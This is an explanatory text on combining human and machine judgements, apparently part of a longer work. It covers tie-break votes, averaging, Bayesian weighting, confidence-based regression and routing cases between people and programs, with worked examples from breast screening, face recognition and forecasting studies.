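Under the tie-break rule, the final answer differs from the machine's only when both humans disagree with the machine. In the example, the two humans rightly overrule the machine 45 times and wrongly overrule it 20 times, which accounts for the gain of 25 correct answers. The rule therefore beats the machine as long as two humans who agree are more reliable than the machine. Two independent humans with 75% accuracy are right 90% of the time when they agree. With such humans, the rule beats both the machine and the three-person vote if the machine's accuracy is between 75% and 90%. Below 75%, a third human would be more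 useful than the machine, and above 90%, the humans overrule the machine wrongly more often than rightly. With humans who are right only 60% of the time, the range shrinks to 60–69%.

### How shared errors shrink the gain

People who trained in the same way and look at the same image often make the same mistake. Two humans who agree are therefore less reliable than the calculation assumes, and they will sometimes outvote a machine that is correct.

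Berger and colleagues model this by treating the first human as a leader. With some probability, each of the other judges gives the same answer as the leader, and otherwise answers independently. They express the resulting overlap as Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their formulas give these results for the same 75% humans and 80% machine:

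| κ between humans | κ between human and machine | Three-person vote | Tie-break rule | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.4% | 86.3% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 78.4% | 80.7% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 76.5% | 78.1% | 80% |

With moderate overlap, the gain over the machine falls from 6.3 points to 0.7, and with more overlap it becomes a loss. The tie-break rule still beats the three-person vote in every row, because the humans' shared errors lower the vote's accuracy too.

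### Six datasets

In February 2026, Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets that contained both human and machine answers. Because the answers were already stored, nobody worked under the rule. The researchers paired the humans in every possible order and placed the machine's answer between their two answers.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine | Gain over a three-person vote |
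|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image network | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image network | 8.5 points |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Image network | 7.9 points |
| Predicting whether defendants will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Two-variable statistical model | 2.3 points |
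| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| Forecasts from ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model | 4.5 points |

The rule needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the three-person vote. It also beat votes of up to 15 people in all six datasets. The researchers had chosen the machine's cut-off for a yes to suit the rule, which could have inflated its results, but the differences remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

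In all six datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tie-break rule. This was true even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the average person. The humans agreed with one another more than chance would predict, and in five of the datasets they agreed with one another more than with the machine. Two humans who jointly opposed the machine were therefore wrong too often for the rule to beat the machine. When Berger and colleagues put the observed accuracies and overlaps into their model, it correctly predicted for every dataset that the rule would beat the human vote but not the machine.

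The rule is therefore a good replacement for a panel of humans when the machine is at least as accurate as they are. An organisation that cares only about accuracy, and already has a machine more accurate than its humans, would lose accuracy by adopting the rule. The main argument for the rule then is that at least one human has independently reached every final answer, which matters where the law or the public won't accept a machine's decision. An organisation that now relies on one human would also have to pay for the extra tie-breaks.

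### Tie-breaks in breast screening

Many breast screening services already use a human-only version of the tie-break rule. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration* for a final decision, as *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes. Some services also send cases to arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman. In the human-computer version, a program replaces the second reader.

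A British study published in March 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a program as the second reader on the stored mammograms of 50,000 women. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. A human reader paired with the program was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, both at catching cancers and at clearing healthy women, and the pairing reduced the workload.

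The arbitrators corrected many of the program's false alarms, but they also rejected some of its correct ones. The researchers had years of follow-up, so they knew which women later developed cancer. In some cases, the arbitrators had overruled the program when it flagged a cancer that doctors found only between screenings or at the next round. The tie-break rule works worst in these cases, because two people will usually outvote a program that detects something they can't see.

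In a linked study of 115,973 women, the program alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, according to Imperial College London. The difference suggests how many detections could be lost when the two judgements are combined. Using the program as the second reader reduced human readings by 32%. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that human and machine disagreed more often than two humans did. Each disagreement needs another expert, which is partly why the saving was less than half. Combining judges who make different mistakes can improve decisions more, but it also creates more ties to break.

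The formula also assumes that the second human, who arbitrates, judges independently. To reach the accuracy it predicts, a service has to hide the earlier answers from the arbitrator until they have decided.

### Averaging two forecasts

An average reflects how strongly each judge leans, which a vote does not, so it can be more accurate than either of two judges without adding a third. It helps most when the two err in opposite directions. If a manager expects to sell 1,300 coats, a statistical model predicts 800 and the shop sells 1,000, the average of 1,050 is closer than either forecast. If the model had predicted 1,200, the average of 1,250 would have been less accurate than the model's forecast.

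Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*, tested combining model and manager forecasts in five business situations. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. The combination was more accurate than either alone in all five situations. On average, its R² was 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast, an improvement of 16%. They also examined a simple rule that gives the model and the manager equal weight.

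Some algebra shows when equal weights are good enough. Suppose neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the worse one's typical error is k times as large as the better one's, and r is the correlation between their errors. The average has a smaller mean squared error than the better forecast if

k² + 2rk < 3

If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, their average beats the better forecaster alone as long as the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. That limit falls to 1.30 when the correlation is 0.5, and to 1.11 when it is 0.8. Equal weighting therefore suits two judges of similar ability who make different errors. It is also a sensible default when nobody knows which judge is better.

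### One examiner and one algorithm

Averaging also works for yes-or-no questions if both judges give graded ratings. The best-known demonstration is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). Participants rated 20 pairs of photographs from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers chose pairs that had proved difficult for both people and earlier algorithms. Twelve of the pairs showed the same person.

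The most highly trained participants were 57 forensic facial examiners, whose comparisons can serve as evidence in court. They had three months to compare the pairs of faces and could use their own laboratory tools. Four algorithms, built between 2015 and 2017, rated the same pairs.

The study measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

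| People | Median AUC | Algorithm | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 forensic examiners | 0.93 | Best 2017 algorithm | 0.96 |
| 30 facial reviewers, who do faster comparisons | 0.87 | Other 2017 algorithm | 0.85 |
| 13 "superrecognizers", untrained people with a talent for faces | 0.83 | 2016 algorithm | 0.76 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2015 algorithm | 0.68 |
| 31 students | 0.68 | | |

To combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's, the researchers rescaled the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings, then took the plain average of the two for each pair of photographs. For example, if an algorithm's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, a score of 0.62 becomes +1.2 on the human scale. Averaging that with an examiner's rating of −1 gives +0.1, which is close to undecided.

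Averaging one examiner's judgements with those of the best algorithm gave a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than averaging two examiners. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach the same median. The combination also made fewer highly confident mistakes than two examiners. Adding the other 2017 algorithm or the 2016 one to a single examiner improved accuracy about as much as adding a second examiner. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not improve accuracy.

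The 2016 algorithm was much less accurate than a typical examiner, yet it helped as much as another examiner would. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, so their errors partly cancel out.

A median AUC of 1.0 is less conclusive than it seems. With 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, the AUC rests on only 96 comparisons, and a few examiners made no errors even on their own. AUC also measures only how well the ratings rank the pairs, so a forensic laboratory would still have to choose the rating at which it declares a match. The researchers averaged the ratings afterwards, so no examiner worked with an algorithm. NIST, the American standards institute that led the study, noted at the time that forensic casework did not yet use such combinations.

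### When the two judges are too unequal

The 2018 results are medians, which hide the pairs that averaging made worse. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues looked at each person-algorithm pair separately in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025). They used ratings from 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, who had seen 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds each. They averaged each person's ratings with those of an algorithm (AUC 0.947) and compared the result with the better of the two alone.

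The benefit of combining shrank as the gap in accuracy between person and algorithm grew, with a correlation of −0.90. For the 2,628 possible pairs of people, the correlation was −0.74. Phillips and colleagues use the name *proximal accuracy rule* for combining two judges only if they are similarly accurate.

Averaging in a person's judgements improved the algorithm's results, on average, as long as the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's. For example, someone with an AUC of 0.855 could help an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947. When the gap was larger, averaging usually made the algorithm's answers worse.

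The human–machine correlation is limited in scope because the study used only one algorithm, which was more accurate than most of the people. A larger gap in accuracy therefore nearly always meant a weaker person. Nobody was better than the algorithm by more than 0.092, so the study doesn't show what happens when a strong human works with a much weaker machine. There is a hint in the 2018 study, where the 2015 algorithm neither helped nor noticeably harmed examiners who were far more accurate than it was.

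The researchers turned their finding into a rule they call *intelligent fusion*, a form of selective fusion. It averages the two ratings if the accuracy gap is below a cut-off, and otherwise uses the algorithm's rating alone. They compared it with averaging everyone, both on these ratings and on those from the 2018 study:

| | 73 people, 84 pairs of faces | 184 people, 20 pairs of faces |
|---|---|---|
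| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Average with everyone, mean AUC | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion, mean AUC | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap worth averaging | 0.092 | 0.188 |

In the first dataset, averaging everyone with the algorithm helped overall, but about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. In the second, averaging everyone produced a lower mean than the algorithm alone. Weak participants caused this loss, since the median pair still did better than the algorithm. Selective fusion removes the worst results by leaving those participants out.

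Carefully chosen pairs of people can sometimes do as well without a machine. In the first dataset, the best possible set of human pairs had a mean AUC of 0.973, not significantly different from selective fusion, while random pairs averaged 0.946. In the second, the best set of human pairs reached 0.961, and selective fusion was significantly better. Every person had to have a partner, so weak participants worsened someone else's result.

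The figures for selective fusion are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned each cut-off on the same ratings they used to test it. The cut-off also doubled from one dataset to the other, so an agency can't copy either number. It would have to test its own staff and algorithm on cases with known answers, which means it can't use selective fusion without data.

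## Combining by weights: confidence, reliability and routing

An organisation with records of past cases can measure how reliable each judge is and give the more reliable one more weight. If the judges also report their confidence, the weights can change from case to case, so a confident answer from the weaker judge can outweigh an unsure answer from the stronger one.

### Adding up the evidence

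The rule that Chair and Varshney published in 1986 gives the best weights for judges who err independently. It comes from Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds (the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer). Each answer multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the judge gives that answer when there is cancer, divided by how often the judge gives it when there isn't:

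odds after both answers = odds before × human's likelihood ratio × machine's likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the combiner can add up a score for each answer. Suppose a radiologist catches 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans, while a program catches 90% and raises a false alarm on 30%.

| Answer | Likelihood ratio | Score (logarithm) |
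|---|---|---|
| Radiologist says yes | 80 / 10 = 8 | +2.08 |
| Radiologist says no | 20 / 90 = 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Program says yes | 90 / 30 = 3 | +1.10 |
| Program says no | 10 / 70 = 0.14 | −1.95 |

The program's "no" counts for almost twice as much as its "yes", because it rarely misses a cancer but often raises a false alarm. One weight per judge, such as log(p / (1 − p)), is enough only when a judge's two kinds of error are equally common.

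With these scores, the combined answer follows the radiologist whenever the radiologist and the program disagree. Suppose half of the patients have cancer. If the radiologist says no and the program outputs yes, the scores add up to −0.41, which multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.67. The chance of cancer falls from 50% to 40%, so the combined answer is no. If the radiologist says yes and the program outputs no, the scores add up to +0.13, the chance rises to 53%, and the combined answer is yes.

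Whether one "yes" is enough depends on the starting odds. In a clinic where 70% of patients have cancer, a "no" from the radiologist and a "yes" from the program leave the chance of cancer at 61%, so either judge's "yes" is enough. In a clinic where 30% have cancer, even a lone "yes" from the radiologist gives only 33%, so both must say yes. The two fixed rules, accepting either "yes" or requiring both, are therefore special cases of the weighted rule. Changing how serious a missed cancer is considered relative to a false alarm has a similar effect, because it moves the chance of cancer at which the clinic should act.

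When the starting odds are unknown, Thomopoulos and colleagues choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and set the cut-off for the total score to match it.

They also worked out what happens if each sensor sends one extra bit that means "sure" or "unsure". For a sensor that detects 95% of targets with 5% false alarms, a "yes" without the extra bit multiplies the odds of a target by 19. A sure "yes" multiplies them by nearly 40, and an unsure one by less than 2. Four such sensors together detect 99.98% of targets with a false alarm rate of 0.13%, compared with 1.4% without the extra bit. That almost matches what the fusion centre could do with the raw measurements.

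### The formula for graded evidence

Suppose two judges each report a number instead of a yes or no. Each judge's numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for healthy scans and on that judge's d′ for scans with cancer. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a number x is then d′x − d′²/2, so adding the two judges' log likelihood ratios weights each judge's number by that judge's d′.

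In this weighted sum, the averages for healthy and cancerous scans are d′human² + d′machine² apart, and the standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity of the pair:

fused d′ = √(d′human² + d′machine²)

A human with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 have a fused d′ of 2.5. If half the scans show cancer and both kinds of error matter equally, the human alone is right 77% of the time, the machine 84% and the pair 89%.

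The formula implies that a weaker judge always adds something, as long as the errors are independent and the weights are right. With the wrong weights, the weaker judge can do harm:

| Human d′ | Machine d′ | Fused d′, best weights | Fused d′, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Equal weights work almost as well as the best weights for the first pair, but they make the second pair less accurate than the machine alone. Equal weighting beats the stronger judge only if the weaker judge's d′ is at least 41% of the stronger one's. Even the best weights help the second pair only slightly, raising accuracy from about 93% to 94%, while equal weights lower it to 92%.

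Overlapping evidence reduces these gains. For unequal judges whose evidence has a correlation of ρ, the model of Steyvers and colleagues gives:

fused d′ = √((d′human² + d′machine² − 2ρ × d′human × d′machine) / (1 − ρ²))

With a correlation of 0.4, about the level found between a person and a network, the first pair's fused d′ drops from 2.5 to 2.14, and the second pair's drops to 3.01, barely better than the machine's 3.0. The gain disappears when the correlation equals the weaker judge's d′ divided by the stronger one's. It returns at higher correlations, where the best rule gives the weaker judge a negative weight, using that judge's number to estimate and subtract the noise the two judges share. This would be hard to rely on in practice, because a small error in the estimated correlation could make the correction harmful.

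### A machine's probabilities and a table of human errors

People often give only an answer, while programs usually give a probability for every possible answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, show how to combine the two in three steps:

1. Calibrate the machine's probabilities. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, fits a single number that makes all of them more or less extreme.
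2. Build a table of the human's typical errors, called a *confusion matrix*. It records how often the human gives each answer for each true category.
3. For each category, multiply the machine's probability by the table's entry for the answer the human gave. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a person says "dog", and the table shows that people call 90% of dogs and 6% of bears "dog". The person's answer then multiplies the odds of a dog against a bear by 15. The combined answer will still be "bear" if the machine rates a bear more than 15 times as likely as a dog. In one example from Kerrigan and colleagues, the person wrongly said "dog" and the machine gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. The combined answer was "bear", with a probability of 74%.

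They tested the method on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled. On a set with 10 categories, the humans were wrong 4.62% of the time, the network 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On noisy photographs with 16 categories, the error rates were 9.99% for the humans, 11.1% for the network and 6.62% for the combination. Adding the network's judgements to the humans' reduced errors on both sets, even though the network alone was less accurate than the humans.

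The method worked with as few as ten labelled photographs. Ten examples can't fill a table with 100 or 256 entries, so the method starts by assuming that the human is about as accurate as the machine was on its training data, and adjusts the table as evidence comes in. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the machine's probabilities with its answers alone, the combination failed on the 10-category set and needed many labelled examples to work on the noisy photographs.

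Their Theorem 1 shows why the machine's confidence matters so much. With two categories, the combination is right when the machine's odds on the correct answer, multiplied by the human's, are above 1. If a human who is right 90% of the time makes a mistake, the machine has to be more than 90% sure of the correct answer to overrule it. Two machines that give the same answers can therefore lead to different results if their confidence differs. The pair makes the human's errors if the machine is underconfident and never overrules the human, and the machine's errors if it is overconfident and always does.

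The "human" in these tests was a worker picked at random for each photograph. The table therefore describes the average worker, and a table for one particular doctor might be more or less useful than this one.

### When the combination counts evidence twice

Step 3 assumes that the human's and the machine's errors are independent within each category. Nalisnick and colleagues proved in 2026 what goes wrong when they aren't. Suppose a program gives a scan a 70% chance of cancer, which is exactly right given everything visible in the image. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time sees only the same image and also says cancer. Her answer adds no information, but the method multiplies it in anyway and reports 90%, although the true chance is still 70%.

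This is more likely to happen with a better program, because a program that extracts everything from the image leaves nothing for the radiologist to add. If she instead relies on information the program doesn't have, such as the patient's history, the method works as intended.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on a collection of skin-lesion images that also recorded each patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. They used simple models to simulate the human. The combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated image program when the simulated human saw only the patient's details, but with the worst-calibrated program when the simulated human saw only the image. On the noisy photographs, with real human answers, the best-calibrated network never gave the most accurate combination.

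This seems to contradict Kerrigan and colleagues, who used the same photographs and found that a calibrated network combined better than a strongly overconfident or underconfident one. Both results can hold if the best setting is close to, but not exactly, perfect calibration. A hospital should check the calibration of the combined probabilities as well as the program's own.

A bare answer also doesn't show whether the human finds that kind of case easy or hard, and the error table averages over both. This loses information whether or not the human and the computer share evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the combined probability generally isn't calibrated within the groups of cases that the human can tell apart. They suggest collecting several human answers per case, which would show how sure people are.

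### Estimating the overlap

Steyvers and colleagues had already tried to account for overlap by estimating it. Their 2022 study used 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of noise, which made 4,800 images. Participants gave 28,997 answers and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high.

Their statistical model assumes that each judge has a hidden amount of evidence for each of the 16 categories, and allows the human's and the machine's evidence to be correlated. It treats the human's rating as a rough measure of this evidence and the machine's probabilities as a much finer one. It estimates the correlation and each judge's ability from cases with known answers, then infers the most likely category for each new image.

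The researchers also removed parts of this information to see how much each contributed. The table gives the accuracy of a human–machine pair, averaged over the five networks:

| What the combiner uses | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and typical errors | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
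| All of these | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Each kind of information helped, especially on the noisiest images. The machine's confidence helped the most, probably because it covered all 16 categories, whereas each person rated only the answer they chose. The human ratings were about as useful as the table of typical errors and are much easier to collect.

In 320 comparisons, a human paired with a network did better than both a pair of humans and a pair of networks only when the human and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes helped a person less than a second person did. All five networks are now long out of date, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. A later study of the same photographs gave mixed support to the finding about confidence.

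### A simpler method: regression

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each judge contributes one number per case. Its size is the judge's confidence, and its sign shows which option the judge chose. The regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

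probability of option A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M))

Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for the human and 3 for the machine, and b₀ is zero. The machine chooses option B with a confidence of 0.5, which contributes −1.5. If the human chooses A with a confidence of 0.9, this contributes +1.8, so the probability of A is 57% and the combined decision is A. If the human's confidence is only 0.4, this contributes +0.8, so the probability of A is 33% and the combined decision is B.

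This is the same kind of sum as Chair and Varshney's, but the weights come from past cases rather than a formula that assumes independence. If two judges mostly repeat each other, the regression gives each a smaller weight than it would get alone, which reduces double counting.

The main test was BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience results. Each question shows two versions of a published abstract, the original and one altered so that the findings are wrong, and the task is to pick the original. Yáñez and colleagues used 100 questions and 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts. The machine judgements came from three sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 family of language models. Each model chose the version whose text it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

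All three language models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved every combination of models, from a single model to all three. Adding a human to a model also helped more than adding a second model. When the researchers removed confidence and kept only the choices, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

On the noisy photographs, removing confidence made no difference to the human–machine teams and improved the teams of two networks. The networks gave very high probabilities to most of their answers, so their confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found machine confidence useful on the same photographs, but their method used the probabilities for all 16 categories. Confidence is therefore worth including only if it varies with accuracy, and how much it helps depends on how the combiner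 uses it.

The regression was also more accurate than the earlier Bayesian model, and much faster. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimated that the Bayesian model would take 12 to 13 days on the neuroscience task, compared with seconds for the regression.

The researchers chose questions and models that kept the performance gap between humans and machines small, because a much stronger machine leaves less room for a human to help. The result therefore shows only that a somewhat weaker human can add accuracy. Each expert answered only three questions, so the regression had to give every expert the same weight. An organisation with longer records could weight each expert separately.

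### Combining ranked lists of diagnoses

Doctors usually write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible conditions with the most likely first, rather than choose between two options. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined such lists from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists by physicians from an online medical platform.

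A program first matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same condition counted as one. For every judge who listed it, a diagnosis then received points equal to the judge's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on that judge's list. The researchers based the weights on accuracy in a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. Each language model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one.

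For example, suppose a physician has a weight of 0.4 and a model has a weight of 0.5. The physician lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) first and pneumonia second. The model lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and pulmonary embolism third. Pneumonia gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 points and pulmonary embolism gets 0.4 + 0.17 = 0.57, so pneumonia comes first. If a second physician with the same weight also lists pulmonary embolism first, its score rises to 0.97 and it overtakes pneumonia.

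Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a physician still improved every model's results, especially those of the weaker models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The physicians and models missed different diagnoses. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. The physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

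The scoring limits how far one physician can correct one model. If the physician has the smaller weight, a diagnosis missing from the model's list can't reach first place, because the model's first choice always has more points. The missing diagnosis can still reach second place, which is useful if another physician will read the combined list. To put it first, the group needs more physicians or a model that lists it.

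Zöller and colleagues combined previously collected answers to written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the result. The models they used date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer of the diagnoses that physicians supplied.

### Routing

All of these methods use both answers in every case, whereas *routing* chooses whose answer to use. The machine might decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person, who decides them alone. Computer scientists call this *learning to defer*. Its main practical advantage is that people don't have to judge every case.

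The ideal router sends a case to the human when the human is more likely to be right than the machine. For example, suppose ordinary scans and scans of dense tissue are equally common. A program is right on 95% of the ordinary scans and 60% of the dense ones, and a radiologist is right on 80% of both. Sending her only the dense scans gives an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 77.5% for the program alone and 80% for the radiologist alone.

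This kind of routing chooses between the human and the program before the human answers, so, unlike blending, it can't use anything that only the human knows. Suppose the program's confidence is 75% for a certain type of patient. Half of these patients mention a telling symptom to the doctor, who is right 95% of the time when they do and 50% of the time when they don't. The router has no data from the conversation, only the doctor's average accuracy of 72.5%, so it assigns all these patients to the program. If the symptom were one of its inputs, it would send the half who mention it to the doctor, which would raise the accuracy from 75% to 85%.

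For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues consider blending the more natural choice when the human has a lot of information the machine lacks. The doctor's answer carries some of that information to the combiner, even if the combiner has no record of where it came from. They also recommend giving the router the program's confidence as an input, which most existing systems don't do.

### Calibration is not enough for routing

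Many simple routers use only the machine's confidence and send a case to a human when that confidence falls below a cut-off. This works only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

Suppose two programs are each right on 80 of 100 scans. One reports 80% confidence every time. The other reports 98% on 50 scans, where it is right on 49, and 62% on the other 50, where it is right on 31. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a radiologist is right on 80% of the 62% scans, sending her those scans raises the second program's total from 80 to 89. The first program's confidence gives no reason to send her one scan instead of another. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image models, makes the same point about a model that always reports how common each condition is. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish between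 cases.

A router needs *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Several recent studies of language models found good calibration without good discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence. All three had average calibration errors of about four percentage points, with no reliable difference between them. But a measure of consensus in the model's behaviour was more than twice as good as the confidence it stated in words at separating high-accuracy cases from low-accuracy ones. *Toward Human-AI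 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some sets of questions, the model's confidence was about the same whether its answers were right or wrong.

Recalibrating a model doesn't solve this. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 was right in 296 of 554 decisions (53%), but its average confidence was 97%. Temperature scaling removed the overconfidence by lowering the average to 53%, but discrimination stayed about the same (0.64 before, 0.62 after). *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that temperature scaling lowers the confidence of all answers together, which brings the average closer to the true accuracy but leaves the right and wrong answers mixed.

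When discrimination is weak, a router sends people many cases that the machine would have answered correctly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.71, a typical value in the studies it reviewed. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 cases, a router would leave about 38 to the machine and send about 62 to people, including 39 that the machine would have answered correctly. The share of correct answers withheld becomes small only when discrimination reaches about 0.95, which no method in the review achieved on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

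Even perfect discrimination shows only where the machine is weak. If the radiologist in the example above were right on just 62% of the doubtful scans, sending them to her would gain nothing.

### What each method needs and what breaks it

| Method | Data it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood weights | Each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and how common the condition is | Shared errors, or a change in either judge |
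| Weights based on d′ | Graded ratings from both judges | Shared evidence, or ratings that don't follow bell curves |
| Calibrated probabilities and an error table | Human answers, machine probabilities and, preferably, known outcomes | A machine that already uses the evidence the human sees |
| Regression | Both judges' answers and confidence on the same cases, with outcomes | Too few cases, or confidence that doesn't vary with accuracy |
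| Weighted lists of diagnoses | Ranked lists from every judge, and a shared vocabulary | Weights that are too coarse, or errors in matching the terms |
| Routing | Human accuracy on each type of case, and machine confidence | Poor discrimination, or human knowledge that the router can't see |

Rare conditions make even the simplest weights hard to measure. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 250 cancers with known outcomes. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, that means about 40,000 mammograms. The error-table method can start with far fewer cases because it assumes something about the human at the outset, but in a small sample the result depends heavily on that assumption.

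Weights can also go out of date when a software update changes a program's errors, and weights fitted to one group of people may not suit another. Schaffter and colleagues suspected this second problem when a formula trained on single radiologists made a two-radiologist consensus worse.

Another problem with routing is that once the machine decides the clear cases alone, nobody records how a human would have judged them. The organisation needs those judgements to find out whether the division of work still makes sense, so it has to keep sending people a random sample of the cases the machine would normally decide.

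## How an advised person would ideally combine the two judgements

An outside rule can use only what the human judge reports. A radiologist who reports "no cancer" may be almost certain or almost undecided, and she may know something about the patient that the program doesn't. If she sees the program's answer before she decides, she can weigh it against everything she knows. This is the main theoretical argument for letting an advised person combine the two judgements.

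### What a report leaves out

The engineers' comparison of tandem and parallel networks implies that, with two judges, an ideal advised person does at least as well as the best outside rule, because she can copy it. Papastavrou and Athans proved in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment* that this holds no matter how common the condition is or how serious each kind of error is. But the machine must give her as much detail as it gives the rule. If the rule receives a score from 0 to 100 and she sees only a warning mark, she may do worse than the rule.

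Suppose a radiologist is right on 80 of 100 scans and a program on 70, and their errors are independent and symmetric. Suppose also that half the scans show cancer and that each judge's evidence follows bell curves. We can then calculate how much the radiologist could gain by combining the program's judgement with her own.

| Who combines | Evidence available | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rule | A yes or no from each judge | 80 |
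| Advised radiologist | The strength of her own evidence, and the program's yes or no | 83 |
| Either of them | The strength of both judges' evidence | 84 |

The advised radiologist does better than the rule because she knows which of her answers were close calls and can follow the program on those. An outside rule could do the same if she reported how strong her evidence was. Her advantage therefore depends entirely on how much she knows about her evidence but doesn't report.

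Gül points out in *Theoretical Bounds in Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* that with more than two judges, either arrangement may be better. On the same 100 scans, the tie-break rule with a second radiologist scores about 86, more than the ideal advised radiologist can reach.

The weaker judge should sometimes make the final decision, with the better one as adviser. In an example by Papastavrou and Athans, the pair made fewer errors this way when the two states were equally common (20% against 21.25%). When one state was 2.5 times as common as the other, the pair made fewer errors if the better judge decided (17.9% against 18.3%). For evidence that follows bell curves of equal width, their numerical results always favoured letting the better judge decide, though they had no proof.

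### The broken leg

Some evidence is too unusual for any formula to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In it, an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. The equation has no input for broken legs, and nobody could add one for every rare event that might keep him at home.

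The equation's 90% means the odds are 9 to 1 that he will go. Suppose a newly broken leg is 500 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. The odds then fall to 9 to 500, a chance of about 2%. A doctor who sees the equation's answer can make this correction herself.

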